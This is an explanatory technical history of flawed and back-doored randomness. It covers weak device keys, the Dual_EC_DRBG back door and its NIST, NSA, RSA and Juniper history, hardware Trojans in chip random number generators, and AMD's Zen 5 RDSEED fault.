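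Other kinds of weak key still turn up. *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones. Eight were corrupted and came from a single chipset, and the rest came from devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes a fault in CompleteFTP, a file transfer program, that left regular gaps of zeros in its secret numbers. Searches of large key collections found 603 RSA keys and 74 DSA keys with this fault. The developers replaced the faulty RSA code in 2019, and the number of weak keys then stopped growing. But a large share of CompleteFTP servers still have a weak key, because their owners installed the new version and kept the old key. In May 2026 the company released an update that checks for weak keys and prompts the owner to replace them.

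### Faults that only a population shows

A router's owner could not have discovered that its key shared a prime with another device's key by examining the router alone. The key had the right length, its two factors were prime, and it worked. Generating more keys on the same router would not have revealed the problem either, because by then Linux would have collected enough entropy to make good ones. Chi and colleagues at Cisco recommend comparing the first key from each of many devices.

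The arithmetic explains why numbers matter so much. Suppose that a fault leaves every device of one model with H bits of entropy, spread evenly. Among n devices there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 2⁻ᴴ of starting from the same seed, so the expected number of matching pairs is:

n(n − 1)/2 × 2⁻ᴴ

Twenty bits of entropy are far too few to be secure, but a manufacturer that compares keys from 100 such devices should expect only 0.005 matches and will almost certainly see nothing wrong. With 10,000 devices, it should expect about 48. Chi and colleagues also estimate how bad a fault is from the number of different keys observed. If 100 devices have only 95 different keys between them, the most likely number of possible keys is about 957.

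Cisco was well placed to try this because it installs a certificate in many of its devices during manufacture and keeps a record of those certificates. Chi and colleagues screened about 226 million certificates and found evidence of weak keys in millions of devices. Most were cheaper products that Cisco no longer supported, but the screening also exposed three new vulnerabilities in products it still supported. On one model of office phone, someone who extracted the key from their own phone might be able to make calls as a colleague whose phone had the same key. Some faults arose from how manufacturing steps fitted together, even though each step could be sound alone. Products that used Cisco's approved hardware source of entropy had none of these weaknesses.

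Finding no matches in such a comparison is weaker evidence than finding one. If a fault left 60 bits of entropy, less than half of what a 128-bit key should have, a comparison of ten million devices would find 0.00004 matching pairs on average. Heninger and colleagues also worried about devices with accurate clocks. Two such devices that start at different moments generate different keys, which share nothing a scan could detect. But if only the start-up time varies, an attacker who knows the device model may be able to list the possible keys.

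## How could a published standard contain a back door?

Debian's computers and the network devices made weak keys because too little entropy reached their generators. But someone who knew one particular number could predict the output of the pseudorandom generator Dual_EC_DRBG even if it started from a perfect seed. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in June 2006 as one of four approved designs, printed all its constants, and kept recommending it until September 2013. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and advises on protecting American systems.

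### Two public points and a hidden number

The name is short for "dual elliptic curve deterministic random bit generator". An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a very large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number, and a computer can do this multiplication quickly even when the number is enormous. But nobody has published a practical way to find that number from the point and its multiple on a large, well-chosen curve. Much everyday encryption depends on this difficulty.

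The standard specifies two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a hidden state. For each output, the generator combines the state with P to get a value r. It then combines r with Q to make the output and with P to make the next state.

Ordinary powers show how this works if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the published constants are Q = 5 and P = 10, and the hidden state is 4.

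1. The generator raises P to the power of the state. 10⁴ is 10,000, which leaves 18, so r = 18.
2. It raises Q to the power r to make the output. 5¹⁸ leaves 6.
3. It raises P to the power r to make the next state. 10¹⁸ leaves 9.

An outsider sees the output, 6, and knows both constants. To compute the next state, they would have to find the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 6. With numbers this small they can try every power, but the smallest curve in the standard has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, which is far too many to try.

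Whoever chose the constants may know a shortcut. They could have picked a secret number d = 3 first and calculated P from it, since 5³ is 125, which leaves 10. Now they only have to cube the output. 6³ is 216, which leaves 9, the next state. The trick works for every state, because the order in which we take the powers makes no difference:

(Qʳ)ᵈ = (Qᵈ)ʳ = Pʳ

Anyone who knows the state can compute every later output, starting with 12 in this example. On a real curve, multiplication replaces powers, so d is the number for which P = dQ.

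Shumow and Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, presented this relation in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. The real generator drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, but that is too few to hide the point from someone who knows d. Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack on the real curve with a Q of their own, and it worked in every experiment.

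A number d exists for any choice of P and Q on these curves, but it matters only if someone knows it. Designers can work out d if they multiply one point by a number they chose to get the other. Deriving the second point from a published text by a fixed scrambling rule leaves them no way to learn d. The two printed points look equally arbitrary either way.

Someone who knows d and has seen enough of the generator's earlier output can predict all its future output until it receives fresh input. To someone who doesn't know d, that output is about as uncertain as the generator's seed.

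### "Do you know where Q comes from?"

The NSA supplied the generator to a committee that was writing random number standards for American banks. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined the effort in 2003, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* (2013) that the work had made little progress since about 1998 and became mainly a project of NIST and NSA staff. Academics rarely commented on the committee's drafts because the public could not freely read them. NIST then issued much the same material as its own standard, naming Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as authors. Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the generator's source.

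NIST had few people who could check the design. In an internal draft that Bernstein and colleagues quote, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" on generators of this type and asked for help from several people, including "one of the NSA guys". The NSA, which had supplied the generator, was therefore also advising NIST on whether it was secure.

The same generator entered an international standard more abruptly. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a draft on random numbers that did not include the generator, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual_EC_DRBG with the same points that NIST later published. ISO's 2005 standard included the generator.

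On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, another member of the banking committee, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key", meaning that someone had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it. Anyone who still had that number could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have come from a method that left no such number behind, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

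By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the back door, and the company applied for a patent on both using it and avoiding it. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA. The department recommended against keeping the application secret. The full application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard came out, and almost nobody noticed. Brown later said he had wanted the possibility of a back door to be at least publicly known, and he expected the committee and NIST to withdraw the default points once it got more publicity.

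Niels Ferguson also reported the problem to the banking committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification, and that NIST could reasonably let other users generate their own. Kelsey says the threat didn't seem real to the committee. At least one company had already built products with the original points, which was a reason to keep those points.

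As a compromise, NIST added an appendix that explained how to generate new points but recommended against doing so. Products could be certified only if they used the points printed in the standard, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell the government certified products with this generator had to use the NSA's Q. Kelsey knows of nobody who used the appendix.

### Bias, and a cause it shared with the back door

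Outside researchers found a separate fault before the standard was final. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was more biased than its proponents had acknowledged. He thought the bias had a modest practical effect but was unacceptable in a design promoted for its mathematical assurance. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his result in May and concluded that the generator was insecure. NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

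Gjøsteen's paper missed the deadline for comments by about a month. Bernstein and colleagues reject that as an excuse, because NIST acted on late comments from two other people.

The bias came from discarding too few bits of each output. Discarding many more would have reduced it and would also have left the holder of d with too little of each output to exploit. The committee could have closed the back door this way without discussing the NSA's motives. Shumow and Ferguson recommended discarding half the bits and choosing a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

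Kelsey reviewed these decisions in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015). He considers the bias slight and theoretical, but says it broke NIST's own requirements and should have kept the generator out of the standard. Both problems came up during drafting. Kelsey blames NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, an editing committee that dismissed outside comments, a committee member who championed the generator, and poor records.

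### Why people went on using it

In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door on purpose, but that outsiders did not know how the designers had chosen Q. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the matter to a wider audience with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007). He advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances.

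NIST wrote to Schneier that it would keep the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers. This was a poor test, because someone who held d could use it on recorded traffic without touching the generator or altering its output. NIST would therefore have had no evidence whether or not anyone had d. A more useful test was whether anyone could have kept d, which was possible.

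Manufacturers had been adding the generator to their products to satisfy the standard, although most cryptographers assumed that nobody used it. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and had no advantage to make up for it. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that 66 of 401 certified implementations included it, although only six offered nothing else. The 66 included a certified version of OpenSSL, whose project manager, Steve Marquess, said that a sponsor had asked for it and "I didn't think anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it". Probably nobody used it in that version, because a bug made the self-test fail whenever someone selected the generator.

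On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Times did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but it described a 2006 NIST standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007. It reported that classified memos appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. One memo called the effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse".

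NIST immediately advised everyone to stop using the generator. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and told users to move to one of the three remaining algorithms as quickly as possible (NIST, 2014). NIST published the final version in 2015. It later said that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the generator's security (quoted in Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, 2021).

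NIST also changed how it writes standards. It now lists NSA co-authors as authors, requires public analysis of any algorithm the NSA contributes, and answers every comment in public. Kelsey thought these changes might help but mostly weren't enough. In Kelsey's view, NIST also needed more cryptographers of its own and a different attitude towards the NSA.

### The RSA contract

RSA Security did more than most companies to spread the generator, because its BSAFE library, which other firms built into their products, used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. In December 2013, Menn cited two sources familiar with RSA's contract with the NSA in a Reuters report, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*. He reported that the NSA had arranged the $10 million contract, under which RSA made the generator the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the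 previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as an advance in security. The NSA declined to comment.

RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST to settle the doubts raised in 2007. It also said it had never entered a contract intending to weaken its products. It did not say whether the NSA had paid it $10 million.

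Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, accepted on its blog that RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it signed. But RSA's reply gave no good reason for keeping the generator as the default after 2007. NIST's approval could justify offering it as an option, since some customers might need it for certification. NIST never recommended any of the four generators as a default, though, and the blog's author knew of no other major provider that had made this one the default.

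### What is proved and what is inferred

Anyone can check the arithmetic that relates P, Q and d, and experiments have shown that whoever knows d can use it as a back door in practice. Bernstein and colleagues describe tests that they and other researchers ran on four widely used libraries. They replaced the standard's points with points whose d they knew, and could then recover the keys of web connections wherever the software actually used the generator.

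There is also good evidence that the NSA chose the points. Kelsey has said so, and Johnson's email fits his account.

We can only infer that the NSA kept d, since nobody has published the d that belongs to the standard's Q. The memos that reporters described point strongly to a deliberate back door, and the agency's conduct is consistent with one. It stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose Q, and it reportedly paid for wider use of the standard. An NSA employee also co-wrote a proposal to make web connections reveal more random output. Bernstein and colleagues could not make sense of the proposal's rationale, and its clearest effect would have been to reduce the computation needed to use the back door.

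Richard George, a retired NSA official who had been technical director of the agency's defensive branch, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and had told NIST to let everyone else choose other points. He also doubted that anyone could exploit the generator in real systems. His account may explain why the NSA wanted to keep its existing points in the standard, but not why it forbade Johnson to mention an alternative. It is also hard to reconcile with the certification rule, which excluded the alternative points that George says he was happy to allow.

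In early 2021, members of Congress asked the NSA questions including whether it knew of the back door when it submitted the algorithm (Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks of SolarWinds*). NSA officials had told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report. According to Wyden's office, the agency then said it could not find the report.

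Someone who has d can prove it by publishing it, but nobody can prove that they have thrown it away. The NSA could have avoided suspicion only by choosing Q in public, using a method that showed no one had d. Kelsey notes that NIST's standards already contained such a method.

### Juniper's own Q

Juniper Networks, whose firewalls had also turned up in the scans for shared primes, is an example of what can happen after somebody builds a back door into a product. Its NetScreen firewalls ran the ScreenOS operating system and provided virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that organisations use to connect their offices across the internet. In October 2008 Juniper released a version of ScreenOS that used Dual_EC_DRBG.

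After NIST's warning in September 2013, Juniper told customers they were protected because it had generated its own Q instead of using the NSA's, and because it passed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through another generator, X9.31, before using it. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that neither precaution did what Juniper claimed.

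Replacing the standard's Q keeps out anyone who holds only the d for that Q. But the new Q has its own d, and whoever generated Juniper's Q might have kept it. Juniper has never explained how it chose its Q.

Juniper meant to use the output of Dual_EC_DRBG only as a seed for a second generator, X9.31, which would produce the numbers the device used, but X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. If it had run, it should have been the better protection, because someone who holds d needs raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG to use the back door.

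The cause was a counter shared by two routines. X9.31 was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory eight bytes at a time, using the counter to track its progress and stopping at 32. Before it started, another routine fetched a fresh seed from Dual_EC_DRBG. That routine left the counter at 32, so the program skipped X9.31. The routine had also used the same block of memory as a workspace, so the rest of the system received the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG as its random numbers.

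The previous version of ScreenOS kept a separate counter and reseeded X9.31 only once every 10,000 requests. The 2008 version reseeded it every time, so the error affected every request. The same release also made the firewalls send longer unencrypted nonces, which revealed more of the generator's output. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from the extra length.

The code was easy to misread. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed out the shared counter. As with Debian's two identical-looking lines, a reader had to know what happened elsewhere in the program.

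Checkoway and colleagues could not tell from the software whether these changes were a series of mistakes or were planned. Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added Dual_EC_DRBG "at the request of a customer", which it would not name. Bloomberg later reported, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, that the customer was the Department of Defense. According to these sources, the department made some future contracts conditional on the algorithm, and Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew about the suspected back door. The department declined to comment.

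### Someone changes the lock

In 2012 an intruder got into the system where Juniper kept the ScreenOS source code and replaced Juniper's Q with another point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's built-in test, so the test still passed. Juniper then distributed the altered software to customers as ordinary updates.

| Period | Q in the affected ScreenOS versions | Who might hold the matching d |
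|---|---|---|
| October 2008 to August 2012 | Juniper's | Whoever generated it, if they kept the number |
| August or September 2012 to December 2015 | The intruder's | The intruder |
| From the December 2015 patch until Juniper removed the generator | Juniper's again | Whoever generated it, if they kept the number |

When Juniper reassured customers in 2013 that it used its own point, it had been shipping the intruder's for about a year.

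Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. It also disclosed a hidden password that gave administrator access. The next day, Reuters' *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015) reported a US government investigation. Juniper said little about how the decryption worked, so outside researchers compared the old and new software and found that the repair changed only a few constants. Checkoway and colleagues later installed their own Q on a NetScreen device they had bought and decrypted their test connections to it.

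Juniper's first patch restored its original Q, which ended the intruder's access but left Dual_EC_DRBG and its back door in place. After press coverage of the researchers' findings, the company promised to remove the generator, and in 2016 it announced that it had.

No government has publicly established who the intruder was. In a letter to Senator Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". Bloomberg identified the hackers as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed all cyberattacks and objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. No one has shown that the intruder read any particular customer's messages, and no victims other than Juniper have come forward. This is weak evidence that no messages were read,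 because someone who records encrypted traffic and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace on the firewall.

### Can a back door be reserved for its owner?

Intelligence agencies call a weakness that only they can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) argues that Dual_EC_DRBG makes sense only as an attempt at a NOBUS back door, because the generator is slow, biased and complicated. Such a back door is meant to let an agency read its opponents' traffic without exposing its own country's.

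Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out the theory before the standard existed. In *The Dark Side of Black-Box Cryptography* (1996), they showed how a manufacturer could build a device that leaks its user's secrets through normal-looking output that only the manufacturer can read. Even someone who takes the device apart does not gain that ability. Their *Kleptography* (1997) extended the idea to systems based on the same kind of hard problem as Dual_EC_DRBG, and Wikipedia's *Dual EC DRBG* traces the generator's design to that line of work. Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues later formally defined such generators in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015). They proved that a back-doored generator is equivalent to a form of public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look random. The generator in effect encrypts information about its own state and publishes the result, and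 the designer holds the decryption key. They also showed that such a generator can have no detectable bias, so statistical tests cannot rule one out. Mixing in a random value that the designer could not have known in advance reliably helps, but scrambling the output with a fixed public function does not, because the designer can plan for it.

As far as the mathematics goes, the NOBUS claim has held up. There is no public sign that anyone has calculated d from the standard's Q or from Juniper's. The intruder evidently couldn't calculate d or didn't need to, and replaced Juniper's Q instead.

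That replacement shows the problem with the claim. The difficulty of finding d keeps others from using the original back door, but it doesn't stop an intruder from replacing the constant with one whose d they know. To take over Juniper's back door, the intruder needed to change only one point and the matching test answer. The output looked as random as before to everyone else, including Juniper.

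In its letter, Juniper maintained that Dual_EC_DRBG had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analysed ScreenOS, told CyberScoop that this was technically true (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*). The hackers did not use the algorithm to break into Juniper's network, but once inside they apparently altered it so that they could spy on Juniper's customers.

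Checkoway and colleagues argue that a back door like Dual_EC_DRBG helps even an intruder who can already rewrite a company's source code. Such an intruder can do harm without it, and the ones at Juniper also added a hidden password. But an intruder who starts with a sound product usually has to make several invasive changes to decrypt its traffic, and a reviewer could notice any of them. Juniper's own engineers had already made those changes to ScreenOS in 2008. The intruders' altered constant then went unnoticed for more than three years in a product that the US government used.

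An owner cannot keep a back door exclusive merely by guarding d, but that does not mean every such scheme must fail. An owner who also controlled every copy of the software and could detect any change to Q would be in a stronger position. The NSA could not have had that control over a public standard that other companies put into their own products, and Juniper, which wrote ScreenOS, did not have it either.

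## Can a hardware source of randomness be trusted?

Heninger and colleagues advised makers of network devices to include a hardware random number generator. Most processors for laptops and servers now contain one, and any program can get random numbers from it. But the processor's owner cannot examine the generator the way researchers examined Juniper's software, and so has to trust the manufacturer and everyone else who helped make the chip.

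### From a noisy circuit to a finished number

Intel introduced its generator in 2012 with a line of processors called Ivy Bridge. A year later, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, described how it works:

1. Two inverters, small circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, feed each other in a loop. The loop can settle in either of two states. The generator keeps returning it to the point of balance between them, and electrical noise decides which way it falls. Each fall gives one raw bit.
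2. A health test checks that the raw bits vary enough. A conditioning step then condenses many of them into a seed of 256 bits.
3. A pseudorandom generator stretches the seed. It holds a 128-bit key K and a 128-bit counter c, and makes each 128-bit output r by encrypting the counter with the key:

r = AES_K(c)

AES is the standard US cipher. After each output, the generator changes both K and c. It takes a new seed after every output when demand is low, and after at most 512 outputs when demand is high.

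Programs collect these outputs with an instruction called RDRAND. A second instruction, RDSEED, returns numbers from closer to the noise source, for programs that seed their own generators. Both instructions set a flag to 1 if they delivered a number and 0 if none was ready. *Randomness generation* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) includes a warning from Intel's manual that many programs running at once can request numbers faster than the circuit supplies them. A program that ignores the flag may then treat the result of a failed request as a random number.

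Engineers normally test a chip through built-in ports that let them read its internal state. Intel left these ports out of the generator because anyone who could read the internal values K and c could predict the output. Instead, the generator tests itself each time the computer starts. It feeds a fixed input through the later stages, compares a checksum of the result with a stored answer, and then checks the noise circuit.

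Outsiders therefore see only numbers that have passed through AES, which look random even if the key K and the input c hardly vary. An independent security company reviewed Intel's design, but that review cannot confirm that a particular chip matches the design.

### A change that inspectors could miss

Becker and colleagues studied whether a dishonest chip factory could weaken a hardware random number generator without getting caught. Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make transistors work. A dishonest factory could change the dopants in some transistors, without adding or moving any parts, so that each 128-bit output depends on only n unpredictable bits. The factory would choose n and know everything else that goes into the output.

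With n = 32, the saboteur would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, as many as there were possible Milk Sad wallets. Someone who didn't know about the change would still have to guess what looked like a 128-bit number.

The 32-bit version passed every test in NIST's statistical suite, which looks for patterns in the output. It could also pass the chip's self-test, which uses the same input every time, so a saboteur who knows the design can work out the correct output in advance. The self-test would still catch ordinary manufacturing defects, so nobody would have reason to suspect the test.

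A suspicious buyer could open the chip, photograph each layer and compare the photographs with the plans. This destroys the chip, so the buyer can check only a sample. The comparison reliably reveals extra wires and transistors, but Becker and colleagues expected it to miss altered dopants. Many other checks compare a suspect chip with one known to be sound, so they don't help a buyer who can't identify a sound chip.

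Inspection is more feasible than previously thought. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants if the inspector strips the chip down to the right layer. They estimated that this takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer, and the process still destroys the chip.

This was a laboratory design study based on published descriptions of Intel's generator and an open library of circuit parts. The researchers did not alter an Intel processor or find an altered one. In slides from August 2013, Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan, meaning a malicious change to a chip. They thought the hardest part of inserting one in practice would probably be learning the design and its test procedure. In the 2014 journal version, they still knew of no reported case. Since then, no confirmed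 case of a processor's random number generator being sabotaged in this way seems to have become public.

Sabotaged cipher equipment has reached customers. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, from internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The weakness was in how the machines encrypted messages, not in a noise circuit, and rigged machines still encrypted and decrypted correctly. Most of the company's staff didn't know about the rigging. In 1992 Iran imprisoned Hans Bühler, a salesman who was unaware of it, for nine months on suspicion of spying.

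### The dispute over RDRAND

Intel wanted programs to take their random numbers straight from its RDRAND instruction. David Johnston, an Intel engineer, told developers they could "eliminate software PRNGs" (pseudorandom number generators) and use the instruction wherever they needed a random number. He also complained that /dev/urandom, the usual source on Linux, failed "often". The weak router keys partly support him, since a program that gets its numbers from the processor doesn't have to wait for the operating system to collect entropy.

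In 2011, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called RDRAND "public and testable" while discussing an Intel patch that let Linux bypass its own generator. In September 2013, two days after the first reports that the NSA had weakened a NIST standard, Bernstein (2013) wrote in *Trojan hardware RDRAND* that Torvalds was wrong. If a factory could make the change that Becker and colleagues described, testing RDRAND would not reveal it. People who made keys from RDRAND alone were trusting Intel, and whoever had enough control over Intel, not to predict those keys.

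Bernstein wanted operating systems to mix RDRAND with other sources. Linux does this with a hash function, a fixed calculation that scrambles its inputs together so that the result depends on all of them. Someone who can predict RDRAND still has to guess all the other inputs, such as the timing of disk activity. Users who trusted none of these sources could add their own random typing.

Torvalds also defended mixing that month, when an online petition asked him to remove RDRAND from Linux. He replied that RDRAND was only one of many inputs, so even a back-doored version would improve the result. By then the argument was mostly about programs that bypassed the operating system and used RDRAND directly. Bernstein expected thousands of applications to do this, with no visible problem in the results. According to him, Intel's Jesse Walker disclaimed responsibility for the company's advice to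 application developers and had apparently been outvoted.

Mixing several sources of randomness fails if a malicious source can read the other inputs before contributing its own, as Taylor Hornby demonstrated on a simulated processor. In December 2013, ianG raised a similar possibility in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say*. NIST's John Kelsey replied that this would take a "way, way more complicated and specialized" piece of sabotage. ianG agreed, but thought the NSA had the means and the budget for it.

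Both points seem right. Without mixing, a saboteur only has to make RDRAND predictable. If the operating system does mix, the sabotaged processor must also detect and respond to what the operating system is doing, which is much harder to build and to keep working as the software changes.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had already stopped taking its own random numbers directly from RDRAND. Theodore Ts'o, who maintained the kernel's random number generator, made the change in July 2012 because direct use required trusting the manufacturer not to have added a back door. Linux still combined RDRAND's output with the generator's as the last step, after the hash. In late 2013 Ts'o moved this step before the hash, so that the hash would scramble RDRAND's output too. Since 2018, people who build a Linux system have been able to choose whether RDRAND alone is enough to count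 the generator as seeded.

FreeBSD, another free operating system, used to deliver the output of RDRAND and of Padlock, a similar generator from the chip maker VIA, directly through /dev/random. At a meeting in Malta in September 2013, its developers decided to stop, explaining that "we cannot trust them any more". Despite its headline, The Register's *FreeBSD abandoning hardware randomness* (2013) quoted a plan to keep both generators in FreeBSD 10 as inputs to Yarrow, a software pseudorandom generator. In versions 8 and 9, the project disabled the hardware generators by default, according to a Debian mailing-list thread, *possible /dev/random compromise (misplaced trust in RDRAND / Padlock entropy sources)* (2014).

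### AMD's zeros

On 16 October 2025, Gregory Price, an engineer at Meta, reported that RDSEED was failing on AMD's Zen 5 processors. He found that a computer under heavy load could return zero in more than 10 percent of the requests that RDSEED marked as successful (Price, 2025, *[PATCH] x86/amd*). Zero is a legitimate random number, but it should come up only about once in 4.3 billion 32-bit values, or once in 65,536 16-bit values.

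RDSEED often has no number ready. In one of Price's tests, with many programs requesting numbers at once, only 0.33 percent of requests succeeded. A failed request normally returns zero with the flag set to 0. Price inferred that the processor was setting the flag to 1 on some of these failures, as if they had succeeded.

Frequent zeros could severely weaken a key. If one 32-bit value in ten is zero, the min-entropy of each value is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, even though its Shannon entropy may still be about 29 bits. If a program joined four such values to make a 128-bit key, and the failures were independent, one key in 10,000 would be all zeros. An attacker who tried that key first would be as likely to succeed as someone making a single guess at a randomly chosen four-digit PIN.

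Linux's own generator was safe. Jason Donenfeld, who now maintains it, calculated that it took 768 bits from RDSEED before first producing output. Even if a tenth of those were worthless and Linux had no other source, about 688 would remain, and it needed only 256. The 64-bit form of RDSEED, which Linux uses on 64-bit machines, later turned out not to have the fault. Programs that called the 16-bit or 32-bit form directly did not have Linux's margin of extra bits.

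AMD published a bulletin on 23 October, rating the fault, CVE-2025-62626, as high severity because someone with access to the computer might be able to influence the numbers. Five days later it added three temporary remedies:

- use the 64-bit form of RDSEED;
- hide RDSEED from software, so that programs use something else;
- treat a zero as a failure, and retry until RDSEED returns another number.

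Donenfeld questioned the last of these, asking, "You sure that's such a good idea?" He gave no reason in the thread on Price's final patch, *x86/CPU/AMD* (2025). Discarding genuine zeros does almost no harm, since it reduces the entropy of a 16-bit value by about 0.00002 bits. A more serious objection is that retrying removes only the wrong values that people have noticed. It works if every misreported failure returns zero and the other values are sound. AMD's bulletin does not explain what in the circuit caused the fault, so a programmer following the advice has to assume both.

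Another kernel developer, Thomas Gleixner, did think that treating zero as a failure was one valid fix. But he thought that correcting every program that used RDSEED was impossible, and that the practical answer was new microcode, the low-level instructions a processor loads when it starts.

Until that arrived, Linux hid RDSEED on Zen 5 processors. Programs check a single setting to see whether the instruction exists, so Linux could not hide the two faulty forms without also hiding the 64-bit form, which worked. Hiding RDSEED stopped some users of CachyOS, a version of Linux, from reaching their desktops. The desktop depended on Qt, a widely used toolkit for graphical programs, and CachyOS had built Qt to require RDSEED. Qt apparently used only the 64-bit form, so the fault would not have affected it. Pavel Machek described the choice as one between a security bug and a broken boot.

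Qt was the kind of program that Bernstein had worried about. In the thread on Price's second patch, *[PATCH v2] x86/amd* (2025), Donenfeld read Qt's code and found that it tried RDSEED first, then RDRAND, and requested random numbers from the operating system only if both failed. Qt's developer, Thiago Macieira, had been concerned that requesting them too often would use up the operating system's entropy. After Donenfeld (2025) assured him that this does not happen, Macieira said he would stop Qt from using the hardware instructions directly.

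AMD's correction reached users slowly. Its bulletin lists release dates from 28 October to 26 December 2025, but most are for firmware that computer manufacturers must then pass on. In May 2026 an Ubuntu bug report, *Apply fixes for CVE-2025-62626 Solution* (Zaiden, 2026), still listed the work as new. The next month, Ubuntu's *[USN-8475-1] AMD Microcode vulnerabilities* announced corrected microcode for two Ubuntu releases. The Linux workaround is catalogued separately, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68313* lists that fix as deferred for versions 7 to 10 of the company's main product. As with Debian's weak keys, installing the correction does not replace a key that a program has already made from bad numbers.

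### Telling an accident from sabotage

Nobody has produced evidence that the Zen 5 fault was deliberate. An earlier AMD processor, code-named Cyan Skillfish, had a cruder fault that made RDSEED return the same number every time, according to TechSpot's *Critical vulnerability in AMD Zen 5 CPUs could make encryption keys predictable*. Linux already checked RDRAND for repeated values at start-up, and in March 2025 Paulyshka (2025), in *[PATCH 1/2] x86/rdrand* proposed a similar check for RDSEED. That check would probably have missed the Zen 5 fault, because Price produced that fault under heavy load and most of the numbers still varied normally.

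Price could find the fault because the zeros appeared in RDSEED's output. RDRAND draws on the same noise circuit, and Donenfeld asked whether zeros could also be getting into its seed. If they were, RDRAND's pseudorandom generator would turn them into ordinary-looking numbers, and "we probably wouldn't notice". Borislav Petkov, who was handling the matter for AMD, replied that RDRAND was not affected as far as he knew. Donenfeld could not check this from the output, and only AMD's engineers could trace the cause inside the chip.

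If a manufacturing defect froze most of the internal state of a generator like Intel's, leaving 32 bits free to vary, its output would be as weak as that of the chip Becker and colleagues designed, and would look just as random. A saboteur would know the frozen values from the start, but after an accident someone would have to work them out. Examining the output would not reveal whether anyone knew them.

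Software often leaves other evidence of whether a flaw was deliberate. Kurt Roeckx's message to the OpenSSL developers is still public, which is why hardly anyone suspects him of sabotage. The equivalent records for a processor belong to its manufacturer and the factory. Even good records may not settle the question, as was the case with Juniper's source code.

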